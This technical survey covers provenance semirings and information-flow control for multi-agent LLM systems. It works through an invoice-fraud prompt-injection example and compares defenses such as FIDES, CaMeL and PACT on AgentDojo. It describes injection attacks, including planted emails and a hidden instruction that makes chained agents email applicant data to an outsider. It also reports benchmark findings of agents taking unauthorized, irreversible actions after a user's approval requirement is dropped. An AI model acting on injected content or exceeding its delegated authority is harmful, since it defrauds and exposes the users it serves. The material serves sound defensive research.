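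The maximum is stricter than this, because sources at the Outside level never add up to a higher one. Three honest strangers who each confirm the account number still stay at Outside, whereas Huang and colleagues would let genuinely new observations raise the probability. The stricter rule seems right for a bank transfer, since a company can rarely tell whether three email addresses belong to three strangers or one. A company that wants two independent confirmations to count can write a rule that names the sources, like the signing rules below.

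### Agents that relay content

So far the labels have left out the agents in between. The email subagent and the coordinating agent both run on language models, and either could change the account number by mistake or because of a hidden instruction. Each agent therefore needs its own token, as each mapping had in ORCHESTRA. If s stands for the email subagent and c for the coordinating agent, the account number from the email has the label u·e·s·c.

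The level of an agent's token is the highest level that content can keep after the agent has handled it. Suppose the company sets s = Outside, because the email subagent reads strangers' text, and c = Tool. If the email subagent also looks up the supplier records and reports the correct old account, the label is u·v·s·c, which evaluates to Outside, so the gate stops a correct payment. This is inconvenient but reasonable, since an attacker who had taken over the email subagent could have it report any number as the supplier's. The payment tool can avoid this by reading the account directly from the records, which gives the label u·v.

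If an intermediary only forwards content, and the recipient can verify that the content is unchanged, for example by checking the original sender's signature, the intermediary's token can be set to 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the authority level as it was (a·1 = a), so this doesn't give the forwarder the user's authority, even though 1 is User in this semiring.

The value 1 is a dangerous default, though. Tannen describes it as the annotation for "data we do not track". If software gave 1 to every unlabeled item, an unlabeled web page would count as the user's own words. Unlabeled content should start at Outside or None. *Agent-Sentry* similarly treats any source it cannot identify as adversarial.

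An intact record is also not enough to make an agent a verified forwarder. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents pass on each claim with its source, its evidence, its support status, a list of the agents that have handled it and a count of transmissions. Software checks that every agent passes these on correctly. But the checks only require the text of the claim to be non-empty, so an agent could pass them after rewriting the claim. An agent that passes the checks therefore still needs its own token. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a way for trust to pass along such chains, modeled on how Islamic scholars judge a saying of the Prophet by grading each person who handed it down.

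### Where content and permission part

Suppose the company can look up the print shop's account number in two places, its supplier records (v) and a confirmation service at the bank (b). Both list the same number. Either is enough to fill in the payment form, so the number's provenance is v + b. But the company's finance rule may require both to confirm an account before any payment, a condition written as v·b.

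If the bank's service is down, b = None. Then v + b evaluates to Tool, so the number is as well sourced as before, but v·b evaluates to None, so the payment is no longer authorized.

The company has to write the finance rule, because nobody could work it out by watching how data moves through the system. A gate therefore needs two polynomials, one that software recorded while the agents put the order together and one that expresses the company's policy. Both can use the same tokens, but a gate with only the recorded polynomial would treat a spare source as a required approval.

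*AGATE* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It checks the origin and scope of an action's authorization, and the provenance of the material the action carries. Its analysis of failures suggests that checking the material is difficult because agents rewrite parameters and often have good reason to reuse content.

### Signing rules and the authority cut

Policies often require signatures from several people. Suppose the company has three directors, p, q and r, and any two of them can approve a change of account. As a polynomial, the rule is

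p·q + p·r + q·r

If p and r have signed and q has not, the true-or-false reading gives false + true + false, which is true.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, ask how many signers an attacker would have to compromise to get a false claim approved. They describe a policy as a family 𝒬ₓ of qualified sets, where each set Q contains signers who can together authorize the action x. They define the authority cut as the size of the smallest one:

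κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

The same number comes from the polynomial. Give each signer a cost of 1, add the costs of signers who must act jointly, and take the minimum over alternatives. These are the operations of the price semiring in Tannen's example of the zoologists. The two-of-three rule gives

min(1 + 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1) = 2

A rule that needs only p gives 1, and a rule that needs both p and q gives 2. Zhu and colleagues report the same values.

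The calculation can go wrong if a signer appears more than once. Suppose p or q may prepare a payment, and p or r may approve it. The rule is (p + q)·(p + r), and its cost is min(1, 1) + min(1, 1) = 2, which suggests that two people are always involved. But p can do both jobs. Multiplying out gives

p² + p·r + p·q + q·r

In PosBool(X) this simplifies to p + q·r, with a cost of min(1, 2) = 1. The price semiring counts a signer twice if they act twice, so software has to simplify the policy before counting. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each signer only once.

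The authority cut depends on four assumptions. Signers control their credentials independently, and nobody can forge or share them. Honest signers don't endorse unsupported false claims. Compromised signers can endorse any well-formed false claim. The software that checks the signatures cannot independently check whether a claim is true. The polynomial shows what happens when the first assumption fails. If q and r keep their keys on the same laptop, l, replacing both tokens with l turns the two-of-three rule into p·l + p·l + l², which simplifies to l, so stealing that laptop is enough to satisfy the rule.

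A valid set of signatures doesn't make a claim true. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the gate accepted false claims when enough compromised signers had endorsed them. Each signature must also apply to the requested action, so their check requires the signatures to be recent enough and to name the claim, the object, its version and the action. A token for p therefore has to mean "p signed this change of account this week". Otherwise, p's signature on last year's invoice would count.

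The authority cut excludes relays because an agent can deliver a signed approval without having the right to sign it. A relay's token therefore belongs in the content's provenance, not in the signing rule.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) applied the same minimum to three coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out the smallest group of people and AI models that could bring each one about. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes required both the assistant and the user. In Full Access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. Full Access therefore made only two more outcomes possible, but the user was no longer needed for any of them.

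Some restrictions made no difference. OpenCode's planning mode stops its main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent could still change them from the command line. Each of the 537 possible outcomes therefore needed only one participant, the same as in normal mode. In a polynomial, file editing and the command line are separate terms, so removing the first leaves the second in place.

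Adding an agent can likewise have two effects. If the new agent q can do alone what p already could, the label becomes p + q and the cut stays at 1. If the system requires q to review p's work, the label becomes p·q and the cut rises to 2. Google's Gemini CLI has an optional AI reviewer that works this way, and switching it on in the default mode raised the average number of participants required from 1.857 to 2.837.

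### "Says", "speaks for" and decentralized labels

In the early 1990s, Martín Abadi, Butler Lampson and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation developed a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request that has come through other machines. It is built on statements of the form "A says s". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, the system may conclude that B says it too. The notation A|B represents A quoting B, so "A|B says s" means that A says that B says s.

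In the invoice case, the coordinating agent C quotes the user U to the payment subagent, so C|U says "pay the print shop". The bank requires U's authority. The logic allows the payment if C|U speaks for U, which means the company trusts C to quote the user accurately. This corresponds to setting C's relay token to 1. Assuming that C itself speaks for U is much stronger, because anything C says then counts as the user's own words. A payment subagent that obeys every order from C has in effect made this stronger assumption.

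The algebra of this logic is close to a semiring. The principal A ∧ B says only what A and B both say, like two people signing the same document, and quoting distributes over ∧ much as multiplication distributes over addition. But quoting is not commutative, because C quoting the user is different from the user quoting C, and a polynomial such as u·c doesn't record who quoted whom. However, one proof is enough to grant a request in the logic, while a polynomial keeps every proof, which is useful when the company later stops trusting one of the sources.

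Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov's decentralized label model of 1997 addressed a different problem, keeping data confidential among parties who don't trust one another. Each label contains a policy for every owner of the data, listing who may read it. In one of their examples, Bob gives his financial records to a tax program whose maker wants to keep its own database secret. The finished tax form draws on both, so it carries both policies, and only people allowed by both owners may read it. An owner may relax its own policy but nobody else's, so the maker must give permission before Bob can see his tax form. Later versions of the model treated integrity in a similar way.

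The four levels, by contrast, depend on everyone agreeing on one ranking. The print shop might reasonably rank its own invoice above the company's old records. Polynomials allow this because each party can evaluate the same label with its own levels, as the peers in ORCHESTRA did. Formally, a value becomes a list with one level for each party, and + and · apply to each entry separately, so the result is still a commutative semiring.

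A user can also raise the authority of a value by supplying it independently, which is the counterpart to an owner relaxing its own policy. If the user phones the print shop and then types in the new account number, this adds a source t at the level User. The label becomes u·e + u·t, which evaluates to User. The email's token stays in the label, so an investigator can still see that the number also came from the email. But if the user only clicks "yes" on a number that the agent copied from the email, the click probably shouldn't count as an independent source.

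### How near existing agent work comes

Most research on provenance for agents represents it as graphs and logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works in June. It represents an agent's run as a graph whose nodes are items, such as messages and tool outputs, and steps, such as tool calls, with nine types of link between them. From this graph it derives a smaller one that shows only which evidence supports which claims, decisions and actions. The two graphs can differ because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The survey found no benchmark in its catalog that tests the complete chain of provenance, and few systems that protect their records against tampering. Only five of the 71 works predate 2023, and *Provenance Semirings* is not among them.

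Several of the newer systems record something like joint use but not alternative use. Tannen says that recording joint use alone "is basically like keeping a log", and that trust requires both. *Agent-Sentry*, for example, counts the consecutive untrusted steps that led to a value. In the invoice case, one tool call searches the inbox and finds the email, and a second reads it, so the account number has a depth of 2. If the trusted supplier records also contain the number, the depth is still 2, because the formula takes the maximum over all sources.

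*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a claim in an agent's long-term memory no more authority than the least authoritative source that supports it. This amounts to taking the minimum in the four-level semiring. The gate reads only fields that the platform maintains, so writing "user-confirmed" in a summary doesn't raise a claim's authority. Under this rule, an account number that appears in both the email and the supplier records stays at the email's level. This blocks some legitimate payments, but it also means an attacker gains nothing by faking a second source.

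Other systems track both kinds of use but compute something simpler than a polynomial. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a logic-based database language, to track how untrusted content influences later messages. Its rules mark each item as tainted or not. Green and colleagues extended provenance semirings to Datalog in their original paper, so replacing those marks with polynomials looks like a fairly small change.

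*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces such marks with probabilities. In its example, an agent wants to send text that depends on two messages, which are confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25, and the limit is 0.5. Checking each message separately would allow the action, as would taking the higher probability. But the chance that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 0.70, depending on how the two are correlated. Because the two probabilities alone don't determine that chance, the researchers compute an upper bound that holds for any correlation.

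Work on withdrawing authority shows the algebra of alternatives most clearly. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) consider an agent that has received authority from two others. If x and y are the tokens for the two delegations, the agent's label is x + y, and withdrawing the first sets x to 0 and leaves y. A simpler system that stops everything below a withdrawn delegation would stop this agent too. In a replay of 500 runs, such a system wrongly stopped an agent in 320 cases, and VERA let the agent continue in all of them. Simultaneous withdrawals have to be processed together. Setting only x or only y to 0 doesn't stop the agent, so a system that handled each withdrawal separately and pooled the results would leave it running without any authority. *VERA* doesn't cover rules that require approval from every delegating agent or from a minimum number of them.

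Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also cover joint authority. For every running task, they store the minimal sets of original grants that would authorize it, which is what a PosBool(X) label contains. They also store which of these sets the task currently relies on. Suppose someone cancels grant A while a task that relied on it is queued. Grant B might also permit the task, but the task can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to B. Without that step, work started under A could carry on unnoticed. Of the work on agents, this is the closest match to the algebra, but it tracks permission to run tasks, not where the content of messages came from.

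*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) applies provenance semirings to language models, but for retrieval, where a system looks up facts and adds them to the model's context. It divides statements into base facts that an approved source supports, facts derived from these by fixed rules, and hypotheses. Every derived fact carries a derivation that software can check. Any statement a language model generates is a hypothesis, and no score or confidence can promote it to a fact. Wang and Wu prove that replacing every learned part of the system would not change the test for certifying a fact. In the invoice case, the entry in the supplier records would be a base fact, and the email subagent's summary would be a hypothesis until someone confirmed it. But *PAGR* is a mathematical blueprint, and it certifies facts, not permissions, so a certified account number doesn't show that the user wanted to pay anyone.

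A search in early December 2026 found no published work that applies provenance semirings directly to messages between agents. Database researchers Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) describe this as an open problem in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, writing that provenance polynomials "do not extend to multi-step agent workflows interacting with external tools". One reason they give is that databases, operating systems, networks and agent frameworks each use different terms to describe how data moves.

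Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Data Environments* that a policy should apply the same way whether data moves through a database query, a program, a file or a prompt. Their research goals include tracking data between agents and through steps such as summarizing. The email subagent summarizes, and the four-level semiring can't assign a level to its summary until the tokens that belong in the label have been identified.

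## Carrying labels through a language model

A language model, unlike a database, leaves no record of which inputs it used to produce its output. When the email subagent writes "€4,000, payable to the new account", the software around it can record the email that went in and the sentence that came out, but not how one led to the other.

Information-flow control labels data, propagates the labels and blocks flows that break a policy. It normally relies on known rules for how each operation affects labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the rule for language models as an open problem. For now, when a model's input combines several sources, the only safe assumption is that the output carries all their labels.

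Researchers have tried to improve on this in two ways. One is to control what the model reads, so that a cautious label fits whatever the model does with it. This can give a guarantee if the labels on the inputs are correct. The other is to estimate which inputs influenced the output, which allows more precise labels, but the estimate can be wrong.

### One label for the whole context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from a basic planner that applies the cautious rule. A planner is the part of an agent that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or answer the user. The paper uses two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining labels, written ⊔, gives T only if all of them are T. This is the same operation as multiplication in the four-level semiring, but with only two levels.

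The planner keeps one label, ℓ, for the whole conversation. When a message with the label m arrives, the new label is

ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ m

Everything the model writes next gets the label ℓ′, including any tool call and each of its arguments. The gate allows a consequential call only if all these labels are T. For the invoice, this gives:

| Step | Its label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
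| The user asks the agent to pay the invoice | T | T |
| The model calls the email tool | T | T |
| The tool returns the email | U | U |
| The model looks up the supplier records | U | U |
| The model orders a payment to the old account | U | The gate blocks the call |

The company controls the supplier records, but the result of the lookup is still labeled U because an attacker who influenced the model could also have influenced which supplier it looked up.

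The rule is sound because the label covers everything the model could have used. The rule holds no matter how freely the model paraphrased the email, and even if the email only affected which tool the model chose. It assumes that the model, the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

But the gate blocked a correct payment. The account number came from the supplier records, and the email contributed only the amount. This is over-labeling, or marking content as less trustworthy than it is because labels spread to everything a model produces. Security researchers also call it label creep. MITRE's low-water mark policy had the same effect on programs in 1977.

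Costa and colleagues tested the gate with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with a set of planted attacks. Without the gate, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner, and with it none did. But the share of banking tasks the planner completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. The share of travel tasks did not fall, because many travel tools are allowed to run after the model has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks.

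Dividing the work among agents helps somewhat. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how restrictive labels spread through different layouts of agents, without using a language model. Each simulated agent keeps the most restrictive label it has encountered. The paper compares every layout with an ideal one, in which agents that need each other's results communicate directly.

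In one test, five agents worked on tasks that each took 20 tool calls, four of which introduced a restrictive label. Routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points, and letting every agent talk to every other matched the ideal. The invoice agents have a central coordinator, which picks up the email's label as soon as it receives the summary.

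Adding agents reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving only a few agents the tools that introduce restrictive labels also helped. Even the ideal layout lost some useful work, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace a way to relax labels.

Microsoft's commercial Agent Framework already includes FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built on the basic planner, as an experimental feature for Python. According to the documentation, once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the item. Tool output without a label counts as untrusted by default. Developers can have the gate block a forbidden call or ask a person to approve it. They can also switch enforcement off at first and use the labels to see what the gate would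 have blocked.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

A planner that never reads the email doesn't take on the email's label. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an injected instruction can at most make it write something misleading.

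FIDES applies this idea selectively. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about the content, or open the variable and accept its label. For the invoice, the planner could ask the quarantined model for the amount due and the account number and receive two more variable names. It would then call the transfer tool with those names, and the software would fill in the values. The call is labeled T because the context is still T, but both arguments are labeled U.

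Sometimes the planner must learn something from the email to decide what to do next. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, and add that type to the label. The answer to "does this email announce a new account?" carries one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy might therefore let the planner read the answer and ask the user about the new account. The attacker can still choose the answer, so this works only where either answer is safe.

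With the gate on and no attack under way, the planners completed these percentages of AgentDojo tasks:

| Planner and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Basic, o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better than GPT-4o. But the basic planner with o1 and no gate completed 96.2% of the banking tasks. Much of the remaining gap between FIDES and that planner is deliberate. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the data contains, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Once the planner opens such a file, FIDES blocks most banking actions.

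No attack succeeded against FIDES with the gate on, but 21 succeeded with it off because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on its contents. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. The test therefore shows that the gate works when the labels are right, but a company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields future attacks will target.

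The policies in the test would also have let the invoice fraud through. For money transfers, the gate checked the label of the call and ignored the labels of its arguments. The fraudster's email contains a false account number but no instruction. The planner would ask for the account number, receive a variable and pass it on, and the gate would approve the transfer. FIDES can enforce stricter rules. In one of the paper's examples, a message must have a trusted recipient but may have an untrusted body. Someone would have to write a similar rule for bank accounts.

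CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email = find_email("print shop invoice")
amount = quarantined_model("What is the amount due?", email)
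account = supplier_records("print shop").account
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call. Here the email is a source of the amount, but the account comes only from the supplier records. The gate could therefore allow this payment, which the basic planner's single label would have blocked.

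CaMeL thus restores much of what the algebra needs, because the program is a known query and the interpreter carries out every step. Only the call to the quarantined model remains opaque, and the interpreter can give the model's answer the labels of everything the model read.

CaMeL's design makes it less flexible than FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan. In CaMeL, tool results can only select among branches already in the program.

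Even that selection gives an attacker some influence. In an explicit flow, content from the email ends up in the payment order. An implicit flow puts no email content in the order, but the email still changes what the agent does. Suppose the program makes an international transfer if the email mentions a foreign bank, and a domestic one otherwise. The email then determines which tool runs, though none of its text appears in the call.

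FIDES's formal guarantee covers only explicit flows, because Costa and colleagues judged that covering implicit flows as well would block too much. *SPA* (2026) covers branches and loops by giving every step inside them the label of the data that controls them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and proves a form of noninterference, the property that restricted inputs cannot affect protected outputs even through control flow. The proof applies to every agent that its formal language can express.

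*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the quarantine. After a subagent reads untrusted text, its label determines which tools it may still use. The email subagent could keep searching the inbox after opening the fraudster's message, but it could not pay anyone.

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models, and it blocked every attack. With four of the models, it completed between 28.9% and 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 46.4% to 60.8% for the same models with no defense. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

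CaMeL's guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database told the agents to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planner never saw this text, but its program inserted the summary into the order for the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole order as its user's request and added a step that sent the email.

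The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instruction. On their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often an attack aimed at the handoff would succeed. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

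These experiments ran CaMeL with no policies on data, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the plan. If the plan were "pay the account that the email gives", multi-CaMeL without such a policy would pay whatever account an attacker had put in the email.

### Keeping only the inputs that mattered

If a quarantined model reads the email and the supplier records together, its answer is untrusted, even if the records alone would have produced it. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed testing whether the records alone would produce the same answer. Their method predates FIDES and CaMeL.

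The model first answers a prompt x using the full context C, which gives a text y. The software then selects the part of the context, C′, that has a more trusted label, and measures how likely the model finds the same text y given only C′. It accepts C′ if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here λ is a tolerance that the developer sets, and U is minus the perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. If C′ passes, the model answers again using only C′, and the new answer gets the more trusted label.

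Suppose a model is asked which account the print shop uses. If an honest email repeats the number in the supplier records, the model is about as likely to give that number from the records alone as it is with the email, so the answer gets the level Tool. The expression u·e + u·v evaluated to the same level in the previous section. If a fraudulent email gives a new number and the model repeats it, that answer is very unlikely from the records alone, so its label stays at Outside.

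The method relies on an estimate, but a poor estimate mainly makes the method less useful. The final answer comes from a run in which the model never saw the excluded documents, so its label is right even if the comparison was inaccurate. The excluded text still has a slight implicit influence, because the full context helps determine whether the software makes the substitution.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personal records, news articles and agent conversations. The method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset. In over 85% of cases in the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than the one from a baseline that asked the model which inputs it had used.

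*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would measure how much information an output carries from each input. These might work for confidentiality, where leaking a little is often better than leaking a lot. They work less well for the invoice, because a false account number contains very little information but is enough to redirect the whole payment.

### A label for each argument

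A payment order needs separate labels for the amount and the account, as the four-level semiring showed. PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues built, checks every argument of a tool call against a contract for that tool. The contract gives each argument a role and a minimum level of trust. Recipients, web addresses and accounts are "targets", which by default must come from the user or something more trusted. The body of a message is "content", which may come from anywhere. PACT ranks sources in the order

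External < Tool output < User < Trusted

where "Trusted" is for constants that the agent's own software supplies. When an agent combines two values, the result keeps all their origins, O, and the lower level of trust, τ:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

In the invoice case, the email's account number is labeled External, so PACT blocks the transfer. The number in the supplier records is labeled Tool output, which is also below User, so the default contract blocks the correct payment too. The company could lower the minimum for accounts. It could also name a trusted procedure, such as a check against the supplier records, that certifies a value for one role while still recording its origins.

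In controlled tests, PACT's security fell from 100% to 80% when the researchers stopped it from tracking origins across several steps. Without this tracking, the text of a web page looked like ordinary tool output after one tool had reformatted it.

The monitor's guarantee depends on correct labels, which PACT has to infer. An argument that exactly matches something the user wrote or a tool returned gets that source's label. Fixed rules and a language model handle the rest, and PACT treats doubtful cases as untrusted. On 20 real tools, PACT inferred the origin correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1%. The most dangerous error was giving a tool's output too much trust, because the monitor then approves a call it should block.

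When the researchers supplied the correct labels in 17 small scenarios, PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. They compared it with simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL that made a single decision for each call. The real FIDES can label arguments separately, and CaMeL's policies receive a record for each argument. The comparison is therefore good evidence that checking arguments one by one helps, but not that PACT is better than the real FIDES or CaMeL.

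On AgentDojo, PACT with inferred labels completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks on the three strongest models, about 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Both systems blocked every attack on those models. But there were only 27 attacks, and the reported rates imply that just one to three of them succeeded with no defense, so the evidence for security is weaker than the evidence for the gain in completed tasks.

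### Reconstructing influence afterwards

After a fraudulent payment, the company would want to know which message caused it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyzes the log of a finished run. It runs too late to stop a transfer, but it can look for influence that other systems miss.

NeuroTaint distinguishes explicit and implicit flows, and adds delayed flows, in which an agent stores content in memory and uses it in a later session. If the email subagent saves the new account number on Monday and the payment subagent retrieves it on Thursday, a system that discards its labels at the end of each session could no longer trace the number to its source. NeuroTaint therefore saves the labels with the stored content.

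To detect explicit flows, the software compares each source with the arguments of the tool call. It looks for a marker string that it planted in the source, then for shared sequences of characters, and then for similar meaning, first across the whole source and then in short passages. If it finds no match, it tests for an implicit flow. A language model receives the agent's history in two versions, the original and one with neutral text in place of the source, and judges whether the agent would still have made the call without the source. Both this judgment and the model's confidence score are estimates.

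Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source really did influence the tool call. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real flows it found. FIDES scored 0.522. Some of the categories show where the difference arose:

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
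|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit flow | 40 | Found 37 | Found 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | Found 28 | Found 5 |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | Found 35 | Found 31 |
| Source present but with no influence | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Source with no influence but on the same topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

The team that built NeuroTaint also built the benchmark, designing it around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. FIDES is also an odd baseline, because it is designed to block risky calls rather than trace their causes. A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, well above FIDES. The systems scored nearly the same on two outside benchmarks, but those measure unsafe actions, not the flow of information.

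NeuroTaint found 93.5% of flows in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, but 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the drop may have occurred because the stronger model refused to follow the planted text, leaving no flow to find.

The 14 false alarms in the last row matter for the invoice. If an honest email and the supplier records contain the same account number, comparing the texts will match both, whichever one the agent used.

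### Telling joint use from alternative use

The algebra requires a record of which sources an order used and whether it needed all of them. FIDES does not record this. Its labels have an operation for combining inputs, but Costa and colleagues note that FIDES never uses the opposite operation, which would correspond to addition in the semiring. PACT's merge rule likewise always takes the lowest trust. CaMeL records where each value came from, but a flat list of sources can't distinguish u·e·v from u·(e + v).

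Removing one source at a time, as NeuroTaint does in its test for implicit flows, is not enough either. Suppose an agent orders a payment after reading the email (e) and the supplier records (v), and someone could rerun it reliably with either source missing:

| How the order depends on the sources | Label | Without e | Without v | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | e·v | Changes | Changes | Changes |
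| Either is enough | e + v | Same | Same | Changes |
| It needs only the email | e | Changes | Same | Changes |
| It needs neither | 1 | Same | Same | Same |

Removing the sources one at a time gives the same result in the second and last rows. A tester would conclude that neither source mattered, even when the order depends on having at least one of them. The tester would have to remove both to see the difference. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, which is over a million for 20 sources, and each would need several runs if the model's output varies.

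Siddiqui and colleagues come closest to recovering alternative use, because their method tests whether a subset of the sources is enough. If every document had its own token as its label, their method would search for the smallest sets of documents that support the output, which are the sets a PosBool(X) label contains. The search is sure to find all of them only if adding a document never makes the output less likely, which isn't always true of language models. It also stays fast only when there are few labels, such as trusted and untrusted. Giving every document its own label would make the search exponential again.

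For exact values, the gate can avoid relying on labels carried through the model. It can look up the supplier that the user named and compare the account number in its records with the one in the order. If the two match, the gate can use the number from the records, and the payment is the same as if the agent had never read the email. The account's label can then safely become u·e + u·v, whatever happened inside the model. PACT's inference similarly looks for a match with the user's words before it checks any tool's output.

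This works for account numbers, email addresses and file names because they either match or don't. Only an estimate is possible for a summary or a recommendation, because two sources may support the same conclusion in different words. The supplier records must still be independent of the email.

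## What happens to permissions and restrictions at each handoff

Agents can also exceed their authority when there is no attacker. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the month's supplier invoices and prepare the payments, but to send no money until the user has approved them. The coordinating agent tells the payment subagent to "process this month's supplier payments", and the subagent pays them all. Every instruction came from a trusted source, but the coordinating agent left out the user's restriction when it delegated the task.

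### Six hundred harmless tasks

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, MasDrift, has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task gives the agents some work and reserves certain actions for the user's approval. In one finance task, the agents must check pending supplier payments against purchase orders and draft a batch for approval. They also have tools to issue the payments, email the suppliers and post to the ledger, but the user has reserved those actions. Tasks average about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. None of the tasks contain text meant to trick the agents.

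The researchers compared nine arrangements of agents: a single agent, four peer networks and four hierarchies. In the peer networks, any agent can pass work to any other, up to six times per task. In the hierarchies, supervisors divide the work and pass it down to workers. Five model configurations used the same model for every agent, and a sixth put a strong model in charge of weaker ones. The paper reports 90,000 runs in total, counting those with two defenses, but its token totals imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran only 200 of the 600 tasks in each undefended arrangement.

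Without defenses, the five single-model configurations had these average results:

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks with all required work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer network | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peer network | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peer network | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
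| Hierarchy, two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

No model exceeded 1% when it worked alone. The two remaining arrangements gave the agents specialized roles, which made little difference. Hierarchies completed more of the work but took unauthorized actions far more often, and the third level of supervisors added many of these actions and almost no completed work. The number of workers can't explain this, because the largest peer network had as many as the deepest hierarchy.

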